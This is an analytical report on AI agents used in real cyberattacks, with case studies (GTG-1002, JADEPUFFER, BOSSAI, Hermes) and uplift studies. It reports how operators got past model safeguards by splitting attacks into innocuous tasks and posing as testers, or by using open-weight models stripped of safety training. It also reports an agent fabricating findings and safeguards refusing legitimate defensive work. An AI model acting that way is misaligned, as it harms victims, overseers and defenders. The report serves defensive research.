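Lin and colleagues published ARTEMIS's code, arguing that human testing is expensive and can't run continuously, and that many organisations can't access closed commercial agents such as XBOW. For example, the glassware firm probably couldn't afford a professional for two weeks, but a free testing agent might have found its out-of-date server before the criminals did. Lin and colleagues also think their release adds very little risk, because similar tools are already public and new ones are easy to make.

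Their own experiment weakens that last argument. GPT-5 scored almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, which was already public. The models that refused to work in Claude Code and MAPTA did not refuse in ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the design of the harness and its instructions. Anyone who downloads a good harness gets both better performance and fewer refusals. Publication matters most for attackers who couldn't have built a harness themselves. Well-funded attackers may not need the help, since the espionage group GTG-1002 had its own harness in 2025.

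Happe and colleagues explain why the security field's usual rules for publishing dangerous work don't suit agents. Someone who writes an exploit for one product can warn its maker and wait for a patch. The developer of an agent has no specific maker to warn, because the agent may attack any product. The developer also can't stop users from making the agent more dangerous after release by connecting it to a stronger model or, if the code is open, by removing its safeguards.

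One alternative is to keep an agent on its provider's servers, where the provider can record what customers do and block attacks. But the provider may also block defenders. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, cybersecurity safeguards stopped Anthropic's Opus, Hugging Face's preferred model, from helping to investigate, so Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model instead. Governments made a similar mistake in a 2013 international agreement on export controls for intrusion software. The agreement threatened to obstruct ordinary work such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders, and the countries involved narrowed it after researchers and companies objected.

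Withdrawing a tool after attackers have adopted it seems to achieve little. ARTEX's developer took it down on 8 October, saying it was meant for learning and authorised tests. Nine days later, a group linked to China began using it against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to CrowdStrike's findings in *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026). *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that copies and a paid edition are still available and that one copy contained a backdoor. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in September and withdrew the open-source version in November, but users had already copied the project more than 1,300 times. Withdrawal may even hurt honest testers more than attackers, because testers lose the official updates and have to trust a stranger's copy.

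Most published harnesses have not appeared in any known attack. Attackers are known to have used 14 of the 154 that Miessler tracks, and seven are connected with confirmed breaches. Those numbers leave out attacks that nobody noticed or could link to a particular tool. The benefits are even harder to count, because companies rarely announce that they have found and fixed their own flaws. A few harnesses have caused a lot of harm, but a ban on all harnesses would mostly restrict tools that have caused no known harm.

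The ARTEX case suggests that any restriction has to come before release. Happe and colleagues discuss review boards that would assess dangerous research before publication, as biologists do for work that could help someone make a weapon. A board could test an agent with the best models available, but it would have to guess what the agent could do with later models.

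## Intrusions in which agents did most of the work

An attacker can run dozens of agents and still do the decisive parts of an intrusion by hand. Few records are complete enough for outsiders to follow an intrusion from one stage to the next and tell which parts were done by people and which by agents. Two of the fullest concern an espionage campaign from September 2025 and an extortion attack that became public in July 2026. An agent did most of the technical work in both, but how much people still had to do is disputed.

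### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after it noticed the activity, the company banned the accounts it found and notified affected organisations.

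The operators built a harness that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. The agents mostly used ordinary open-source penetration testing tools. The group's own development work went into connecting those tools to the model.

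| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Named the targets and started the harness |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding a way in | Found a flaw, wrote an exploit and tested it | Approved the move to exploitation |
| Lateral movement | Collected passwords and keys, and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed them and approved their use on sensitive systems |
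| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved the final exfiltration |
| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Probably passed the access on to other teams |

If GTG-1002 had attacked the glassware firm, an operator would have entered the firm's name and left. Claude would have found the out-of-date server, shown that an exploit worked on it and written a summary. The operator would then have returned to decide whether to break in.

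The last human approval, on what to exfiltrate, may have come after Claude had already copied the data out of the database. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude logs in with stolen credentials, extracts the account details, creates an account for getting back in and downloads the results. A person then reviews the findings and approves what to exfiltrate, which probably means deciding what the group will keep.

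### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It bases this on the pace and number of requests and on patterns of activity, but does not define a unit of work. It does give times for two examples, from which one can calculate the person's share:

Person's share = person's minutes ÷ (person's minutes + Claude's minutes)

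| Example | Claude's time | Person's time | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
| Taking data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |

People's share of the work is lowest if the shortest review is paired with the longest run, and highest in the reverse case. If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long ones, people did only 3 to 5% of the work by time. Anthropic's overall estimate of 10 to 20% is well above that, so it must either include work outside these examples or measure something other than time.

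Time is a poor measure of who did the work. If Claude had taken twice as long to find the same flaw, its measured share of the work would have been larger, even though it would have performed worse. Measuring by time also gives two minutes spent deciding whether to attack a government agency less weight than an hour of routine scanning.

The examples don't include the time people spent building the harness before the attacks could begin. The harness also did some of the work that seems to be counted as Claude's in the percentage. It tracked each attack, moved it from one stage to the next and combined the results of different sessions.

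The times are better evidence of how little attention an operator had to give an intrusion. Even with ten minutes of review for every hour of Claude's work, one operator could have run about six intrusions at once.

Anthropic also points to the campaign's speed, which at its peak involved thousands of requests, at several per second. That is too fast for a person to type, but a simple script could send requests just as quickly. The better evidence is that Claude took in far more text than it wrote. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was analysing stolen data, because a model advising a person would have written longer explanations.

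### Discoveries that were not real

Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made some up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and some of the discoveries it called critical were public information. Anthropic says the operators had to check every result carefully, which it considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Such careful checking is hard to fit into reviews of 2 to 10 minutes. The operators may have done much of it at other times, in which case they did more work than the examples show. Claude could also have tested some claims itself. In the first example, it confirmed that its exploit worked by having the target's system contact a server the attackers controlled, and trying a password is just as easy. It's much harder to test whether a stolen document is secret or valuable, and an operator would have had to know the subject to do so.

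Anthropic does not say how often Claude's claims were false. ARTEMIS, the testing agent described earlier, also reported failed logins as successful, so the problem was not specific to this group's harness.

### Objections to Anthropic's account

Sceptics complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence. Its 13-page report names no victims and includes no traces of the attacks, such as server addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. Outsiders therefore have to rely on Anthropic's word for the number of targets, the share of the work that Claude did and the link to the Chinese state. Anthropic also sells Claude, and it ends the report by recommending that defenders use AI.

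Some of the gaps have reasonable explanations. Victims of espionage rarely want publicity, and Anthropic says it shared information with authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations. Indicators of compromise would also have been less useful because many legitimate testers use the same open-source tools. But the attackers must have used some servers of their own, which would have provided useful indicators, and Anthropic could have published more timings or a count of the false findings without identifying anyone. It also gives no evidence for its attribution to China.

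Later cases make the general description of GTG-1002's campaign more believable. Researchers have found agents' logs on attackers' servers, and those agents did many of the same tasks. However, these logs can't confirm that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in GTG-1002's campaign.

The other main objection is that most of the attacks failed. If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one in six of its targets. Anthropic may have missed some successes, though, and its bans probably cut other attempts short. A failed attempt might also have taken an operator only a few minutes, and a spy agency may be satisfied with access to five important organisations.

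It's hard to say whether one in six is a poor success rate, because nobody has a comparable figure for human teams attacking the same organisations. Claude's rate is good evidence that it could not reliably break into large organisations in 2025, but it doesn't show who did the work in the intrusions that succeeded.

### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first documented ransomware operation run by a language model. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) uses its title as the attacker's name and describes the machine the attacker entered through and the real target, a production database server.

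The attack began on an internet-facing machine running Langflow, a popular open-source tool for building AI applications. Langflow had a known flaw, already fixed in newer versions, that let anyone run code on the machine without logging in. Once inside, the agent searched for passwords and keys to AI services, cloud accounts, databases and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's own database, scanned the internal network and opened a file store that still used its default password. To keep its access, it scheduled a task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

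The agent then logged in to the database server as root, which gave it full control of the database. The same server ran Nacos, a service that stores the settings a company's programs need to work together. The agent tried several ways to take over Nacos, including a flaw from 2021 and a default signing key that had been public since 2020. It also used its control of the database to give itself an administrator account.

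Clark agrees that none of these techniques was new or sophisticated. Penetration testers would have reported all of these weaknesses, and the victim could have fixed them with updates and new passwords.

The Langflow machine may have been a honeypot. Clark mentions text "planted" for the agent to read, and says that one file the agent saved ended up inside a "jail" as evidence, but he does not call the machine a decoy. A honeypot would explain how Sysdig could capture more than 600 of the agent's programs. It would also explain why Sysdig knows less about the database server, which it describes from the programs it captured on the Langflow machine.

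### A correction in 31 seconds

Sysdig's best evidence that the agent acted autonomously is how it recovered from a mistake. The agent created an administrator account in Nacos, but its first login failed. Twelve seconds later, it tested two possible explanations at once. After another 19 seconds, it sent a 15-line program that deleted the faulty account and created a new one by a different method. The next login worked.

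A person could hardly have read the result, found the cause and written the new program in 31 seconds. An ordinary script could have run that fast, but only if its author had expected this particular failure. The agent corrected other mistakes in the same way. For example, when a command to delete a database failed because of links to other data, the agent's next command dealt with those links first.

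The agent also responded to the planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood it, and did so again in sessions weeks apart. Its programs were full of notes explaining why it had chosen each target, though these are weaker evidence because a person could have pasted in code that a chatbot had written. Together with the speed of the corrections and the response to the text, the notes are good evidence that a model was choosing the next step throughout the recorded attack.

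### Why payment could not have restored the data

The agent encrypted the settings stored in Nacos, deleted the originals and their history, and left a note demanding Bitcoin. Two minutes later, it posted a corrected note that gave the number of encrypted items as 1,342.

Ransomware criminals normally keep the key that reverses the encryption so they can sell it to the victim. This agent generated a random key, displayed it once, and neither saved it nor sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. However, the agent evidently received the output of its other commands, so a record of its session might contain the key, though the attackers would have had to realise this and look for it.

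The agent also deleted entire databases. According to a note in its code, it had already copied the data to another server. Sysdig found no evidence of a copy, without which the attackers could not return the data.

Clark can't tell whether the operator controlled the payment address or the ransom would have gone to a stranger. Bitcoin's developer documentation uses the same address as an example, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. The address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin.

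An experienced extortionist would have avoided these mistakes, since victims have little reason to pay a group that can't restore their files. Most likely, nobody checked the agent's plan before it ran. The attack was still effective as an act of destruction.

### The dispute over "end to end"

Clark describes the operation as driven "end-to-end" by a model, but the origin of the root credentials is unknown. Those credentials gave access to the database server, which made the rest of the attack possible. Sysdig did not see the agent steal them. A person might have bought them and given them to the agent, or the agent might have found them in a session that Sysdig did not record.

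A person must also have started the agent and given it some goal. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so it doesn't know whether the operator named the victim or told the agent to find one.

Other security companies were calmer about the case. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) gives a slightly different summary, in which the attacker exploited the Langflow flaw and the model did the rest.

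Clark's description fits the part of the attack that Sysdig recorded on the two machines, from the search for passwords to the ransom note. Sysdig saw no sign that a person approved any step in between, whereas GTG-1002's operators approved several. The description is too strong for the whole crime, which also includes choosing a victim, getting the database credentials and collecting the money. JADEPUFFER's agent had an easier job than GTG-1002's because the machines it attacked had old flaws and default passwords.

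The attacker later returned to the same environment with new ransomware called ENCFORGE, according to *The Ransomware That Runs Itself* (Callahan, 2026). Sysdig describes ENCFORGE as built to destroy AI models.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Agents are better suited to stealing credentials from many organisations than to extortion, because the work is repetitive. In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a campaign in which an attacker, apparently motivated by money, compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of the year.

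The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up the agents there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes the setup as a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for scanning other organisations' systems and collecting credentials from them. The agents fixed their own errors and switched between network addresses without an operator.

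According to ITPro, the six hours covered planning and building the campaign as well as running it. The first two are more impressive, because a script can also scan thousands of systems in an afternoon once someone has written and debugged it. The six hours probably do not include breaking into the cloud systems, which the attacker had done before the agents started.

One organisation can lose hundreds of credentials at once, and some may be out of date or give access to nothing of value, so the number of stolen credentials does not measure the number of victims or later break-ins.

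*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, predicting that criminals would gravitate to attacks "faster than we can respond to". A campaign like this one is already over by the time a company replaces stolen passwords the next morning.

### BOSSAI

The operator of BOSSAI, a set of 12 agents, had a much harder time. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes one person in Taiwan who aimed the agents at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. Acronis found the operator's server, which held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history and victims' data.

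The agents collected data or gained access at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). In the most serious confirmed theft, they took fire and ambulance dispatch records for seven districts of Taipei, including the times and street-level locations of incidents. At a company that makes dispatch technology, the agents logged in to a database with its default password and reached at least 18 tables. In Thailand, they took data from three universities after identifying 489 possible targets at 45 institutions.

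It's less clear whether patients' data was stolen. The agents found a Taipei fire department website that showed patient records from 2018, including heart readings and ambulance video, to anyone who visited it. Acronis reports confirmed thefts of medical data in its summary, but The Hacker News points out that Acronis' detailed account of this website says only that the records were exposed.

The agents in BOSSAI, which Acronis calls a "mesh" of agents working together, could not communicate with each other. An agent could scan a university alone, but the operator had to copy its output and paste it into another agent.

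Commercial models helped build the system but repeatedly refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them. Several asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator resorted to locally run models with their safety training removed, but these were less capable and made many mistakes. A scanning tool reported a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre.

The operator had also told the agents not to bother him. They passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their assignment, although he would probably have wanted it. They also produced more data than one person could easily review. The operator saved time at first because the agents asked him fewer questions, but he then had to search through everything they had done for useful results and mistakes.

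### Thailand's finance ministry

In July 2026, another exposed server let researchers observe an intrusion in progress. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), by Hunt.io and the security researcher Bob Diachenko, describes 585 files that included attack code, stolen credentials and logs from Hermes, an open-source AI agent. The attackers had switched off the prompts that ask a person to approve risky commands.

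The attackers had working access to the ministry's network, but Hunt.io could not establish how they got in. They had placed a hidden program on one of the ministry's web servers, written scripts for particular internal systems, and prepared a custom remote-control program called Hades for Windows and Linux. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that several clues pointed to Chinese-speaking operators, though Hunt.io did not name a group. The ministry has not publicly acknowledged the intrusion.

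Hunt.io says that Hermes largely drove the attack, but the five logs it describes cover a narrower set of tasks. In them, Hermes checks ministry machines for ways to gain higher privileges, lists files and services, and searches a web directory that held personnel records going back to 2012. One log is full of errors, apparently because Hermes produced more output than the server could handle.

The logs are good evidence that Hermes explored the network without supervision. They don't show it breaking in, writing the custom scripts or installing Hades, and people may have done all of that. Hunt.io found no evidence that the attackers had copied the ministry's documents out of the network, but they had credentials that could help them return.

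Unit 42 describes another attacker whose Hermes agent failed to exploit a target because the target's settings were too restrictive. Without being told to, the agent then searched for other serious known flaws, starting with ten families of products.

### Google's November 2026 report

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attacks by agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Google announced the findings under a more dramatic title, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

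A software update that repairs a flaw also reveals it, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Attackers now have agents that continuously examine updates, work out which flaw each one repairs and build an attack on systems that have not installed the update. Google says the agents do this without human involvement, according to Mancini's article *Google* (The Hill, 2026).

If this becomes common, companies will have less time to install each update. The exploitation figures discussed earlier end in June 2026, too early to show whether these agents have had an effect.

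Google's scale, which is more cautious than its headline, places current activity at "Stage 5", in which models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator still involved. That description also fits GTG-1002, which was active more than a year earlier, so the change since then is probably in how many attackers work this way. Hultquist says the attacks exploit unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale, without groundbreaking methods. Google used the same announcement to promote its AI defence products.

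*Switzerland Confirms First AI-Agent Cyberattacks on Local Organisations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that, after confirming the first attacks by AI agents on Swiss organisations, the Swiss government urged companies to patch internet-facing systems within 24 hours. Few of the volunteer maintainers or small firms described earlier could do that.

### Entry routes, decisions and results

| Case | Entry route | Known or likely human decisions | Result |
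|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Flaws that Claude found in the targets' systems | Targets, exploitation, use of credentials, final exfiltration | A handful of confirmed intrusions among about 30 targets |
| JADEPUFFER | An old Langflow flaw, then database credentials of unknown origin | Setting up and starting the agent | Loss of 1,342 settings and whole databases |
| Six-hour campaign | A break-in to one organisation's cloud systems, then mass scanning | The choice of cloud systems and the agents' instructions | Thousands of credentials |
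| BOSSAI | Website flaws, default passwords and records open to anyone | General aims and the transfer of results between agents | Data or access at about 10 of several hundred organisations |
| Thai finance ministry | Unknown | The target and the agent's tasks, but not each command | Access to several systems, with no sign of stolen documents |

The JADEPUFFER and BOSSAI intrusions relied heavily on known flaws and weak passwords. GTG-1002 is the clearest case of an agent working out for itself how to break into major organisations, but it also has the least public evidence.

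Removing human approvals did not reliably make the attacks more successful. The agents in the six-hour campaign worked well without an operator, but they were repeating one well-defined task. JADEPUFFER's agent had more freedom and probably lost the key it needed for extortion. BOSSAI's agents skipped a target that their operator might have valued. GTG-1002 required human approval for the most important decisions and reached the most valuable victims. It also had more resources and a stronger model than BOSSAI's operator, so the approvals may have had little to do with its success.

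Other attackers divide the work of a single intrusion between people and agents. *3AM Hits European Schools*, which Baciu wrote for the security company Bitdefender in November 2026, describes a ransomware attack in which some parts showed a person at the keyboard and others showed an agent working in a loop. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 divided its work in a similar way.

Whether an attack counts as a "first" depends heavily on how people define autonomy. In August 2026, CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* described an attack by suspected Chinese hackers as the first publicly known autonomous AI hack of a government. Anthropic had reported successful intrusions at government agencies nine months earlier, although people had approved the main steps. In July 2026, the agent in the Thai ministry had run without approvals.

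By December, details were available about how fast such attacks moved. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider. Microsoft linked the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI, one of the public testing frameworks. The attacker reached subscriber records and planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes.

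## How much speed, scale and skill attackers gain

The intruder at the internet provider reached three servers within 13 minutes. That is fast, but nobody knows how long the same intruder would have needed without AI. Researchers use the term "uplift" for what a person can do with a model beyond what the same person could do with search engines, published exploits and existing hacking tools.

Attackers already had plenty of help from older aids, so the comparison has to include them. A study outside cybersecurity, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), compares beginners who could use models with beginners who had only the internet. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. If the internet-only group had worked from memory, the gap would probably have been wider, but part of it would have come from access to information that anyone can look up.

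Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Investigators of a real attack can only estimate this, because they can't observe the same attack without AI.

Uplift can also mean a gain in speed, scale or skill. If the glassware group writes its remote-control program in a day instead of a week, it gains speed. If one member can attack ten firms at once, it gains scale. If nobody in the group could have written the program at all, it gains skill. Faster attacks leave defenders less time to react, greater scale makes small firms worth attacking, and greater skill lets new people become attackers.

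### Why a faster stage may barely shorten an attack

Suppose the attack on the glassware firm takes 120 hours from the first search to the ransom payment. The table shows what happens if a model makes only the tool-writing ten times faster, and then if it makes all of the group's own work ten times faster.

| Stage | Without a model | Faster tool-writing | All the group's work faster |
|---|---|---|---|
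| Researching staff and writing the email | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Preparing tools | 20 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Waiting for somebody to enter a password | 30 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Exploring the network and copying data | 20 hours | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Waiting for the firm to pay | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Total | 120 hours | 102 hours | 75 hours |

Writing tools ten times faster shortens the attack by only 15%. The general rule is:

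New time ÷ old time = 1 − p + p/s

Here p is the stage's share of the original time and s is how many times faster it becomes. Tool-writing takes a sixth of the time, so the attack now takes 1 − 1/6 + 1/60 = 0.85 of the original time. Even if a model wrote the tools instantly, the other stages would still take 100 of the original 120 hours.

When all of the group's own work becomes ten times faster, the attack still takes 75 hours, 70 of them spent waiting. But the group works five hours per victim instead of 50, so it could attack ten firms with the same effort if it could find and keep track of them. A modest gain in speed can therefore come with a large gain in scale. The firm's defenders would also have two hours instead of 20 to catch the intruders inside the network.

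### A randomised trial with 157 people

The best evidence on individual attackers comes from a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people, both novices and people with a technical background. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a complete attack. Half the participants could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest worked without AI.

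AI raised the share of novices who finished the easiest chain by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5 points. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. If a trial had 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and 20% of those without it finished, an 18-point gain would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The true gain could then be anything from nothing to nearly 40 points. The actual trial was too small to rule out a large benefit for novices or to establish a small one.

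Another weakness of the speed figures is that they include only people who finished. AI may have helped some slower participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, so the finishers with AI and those without it may differ in ability, even though the researchers assigned people to AI at random.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If they are right, models may matter more for increasing the number of beginners who get past the first step of an attack than for helping with the hardest step.

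The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of the people refused needed at least three follow-ups. An attacker could switch to an open-weight model, as BOSSAI's operator did, though that model would be somewhat less capable.

### The same challenges a few months later

RAND's results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and model fees for all of them totaled less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, most people given eight hours and a chatbot failed the harder challenges.

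This is strong evidence of a gain in skill on these challenges. Almost nobody could finish the harder ones unaided, but now anyone who can install Claude Code probably can. However, the researchers ran the agent themselves, so they didn't test whether novices could do it. They also switched to newer models at the same time as they switched from chatbots to an agent that runs commands itself, so the improvement may come as much from the agent software as from the models. In at least one run, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

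Rapid progress is plausible in any case. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute measures the length of cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks a model completes 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would roughly triple between August 2025, the date of the trial's models, and April 2026.

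Sperisen and colleagues think unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", but they point out that nobody was defending the systems in their tests. In a real network, an administrator might notice the agent and shut it out, and may have AI too.

Early users of stronger models were more cautious. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that people testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models in real environments found that using them may still require significant human expertise. The two findings are compatible because a company's network lacks the known solution and clear sign of success that a training challenge has, so somebody has to direct the model and judge its results.

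### Beginners and experts in a hacking contest

A larger but less controlled comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 security challenges on the training platform Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams.

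The teams chose whether to enter with an AI agent. Those able to connect one to a contest are probably keener and more skilled than the average entrant, so they might have done better even without it. The 27-point gap therefore probably overstates the effect of AI, by an unknown amount.

News reports disagree about who gained most, perhaps because they describe different gains. Help Net Security says lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage in solving challenges, while IT Brief New Zealand describes large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. In the organiser's figures, published by Business Wire, elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as much in the same time, compared with 1.4 times across all teams. But the best AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the best human-only teams 16%, which is 1.7 times the solve rate, compared with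 3.2 times across all active participants. AI seems to have helped strong teams mainly to work faster and weaker teams to solve challenges they otherwise couldn't. RAND's novices also seem to have gained more than its technical participants.

Other studies measure different things. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares people using AI in a 24-hour contest with agents working alone, which measures what the people added. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) focuses on one novice who used a hacking agent for almost a year. The ARTEMIS study compares an agent with professionals, but does not compare similar professionals working with and without one. The scores in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra measure what the model can do, but uplift also depends on what its users could already do.

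The phishing trials come closest to measuring scale, because they compared the cost of doing the same work by hand and with a tool. No comparable measurement exists for a whole intrusion.

### GTG-50014, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and threatens to publish it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes several suspected affiliates under the name GTG-50014. They seem to have worked separately with their own tools, so the figures below are not all one person's work.

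One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. The system sorted the working credentials into more than 100 types. Most of the breaches that Anthropic links to this affiliate began with credentials from this search or from a second search for developers' access tokens.

The attack's scale is clear from the 1.8 million apps, but AI's contribution to it is not. Ordinary software can search an app for keys, and Anthropic notes that criminals scoured the internet for ways in before AI. A competent programmer could have built something similar without a model. We can't tell from the number of apps whether the model saved the person behind the project weeks of work or made the project possible.

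In another breach, the attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic gives no time for a similar breach without AI, so it is unclear how much time AI saved. An experienced intruder might have needed even less time if the token already had wide permissions, but three hours would be impressive if the attacker had to work out an unfamiliar set of cloud services.

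A different affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. The 200 customers are another sign of scale, but much of it comes from the choice of victim, since a single break-in at a provider can reach all its customers' data with or without a model. The agents' share of the work is better evidence of uplift, because it suggests the affiliate had time to attack someone else.

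The evidence for a gain in skill is Anthropic's description of how the affiliates worked, since none of these figures measures skill. The affiliates often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open, and let it explore the victim's systems, write scripts and keep trying until it finished. Anthropic says that very often the operator may not have understood those systems. If so, Claude supplied knowledge the operator lacked, though a capable person may also stop studying the details once an agent can handle them. One affiliate claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies they had also robbed and extorted, which suggests some ability, unless Claude found those flaws too.

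The attackers stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. The size of the theft isn't evidence that AI helped them much, since ShinyHunters was already known for stealing data on a large scale.

### Looking for an effect in crime figures

If models gave most attackers a large advantage, it should eventually show up in crime statistics. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FBI received over 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI in 2025, with losses above $893 million. That is about 5% of the $16.6 billion that Americans reported losing to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024.

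That 5% is a poor estimate of AI's effect. Victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the message that fooled them, so the true share of fraud that involves AI may be much higher. But the fraudsters would have stolen some of the $893 million without AI. The figure also leaves out most of what happens in an intrusion, because it measures fraud. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there was still little systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail are.

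Ransom payments are even harder to interpret. If models let criminals attack twice as many firms while better backups halve the share of victims who pay, total payments stay the same. They can also rise because a few large companies pay enormous sums.

The time intruders take to get from the first machine to a second would be a more direct measure of speed, but it has a similar problem. The average could fall because AI agents explore networks faster, because intruders have stolen better passwords, or because defenders now catch slower intruders before they reach a second machine. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to know which intruders used a model, and incident responders often can't tell.

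The other totals are also ambiguous. Miessler's count of AI incidents has risen steeply, but it depends on what companies publish. Phishing's share of breaches has stayed flat, and causes other than AI could plausibly explain most of the drop in the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation. These figures are compatible with AI having a moderate effect that other changes hide, but they fit less well with the idea that it had already transformed ordinary cybercrime by early 2026.

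### What criminals tell each other

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 conversations from January to July 2025 on 21 forums where criminals trade tools and advice. It concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" and that only a small core had real expertise. Many products sold as criminal AI were scams or had little value. Forum users also worried that AI companies would report them to the police and that criminal tools contained backdoors.

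Those conversations ended before Anthropic disclosed the first extortion case involving a coding agent. A longer study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), collected 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI or related terms. The researchers examined about 3,200 of them closely and later added data from January to July 2026. Up to the end of 2025, people who could already program found models useful for ordinary coding, while beginners got little from them. The researchers found no credible account of a forum member using a model to find a new vulnerability.

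In January 2026, forum members began using Claude widely for coding, as legitimate programmers were doing. Even then, they used it mostly for general software and administrative chores. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful out of it, and many people who announced a finished program then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Prices for software work fell. Hughes and colleagues saw no major disruption of the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026, and their main advice to governments and industry is "don't panic".

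Their explanation is that a lack of programming skill rarely held these criminals back. Beginners could already buy or download ready-made scripts, and running a criminal business depends more on finding customers, avoiding bans and moving money. A model that writes code ten times faster would therefore speed up the whole operation only a little, as in the glassware example, because most of the time goes on other tasks.

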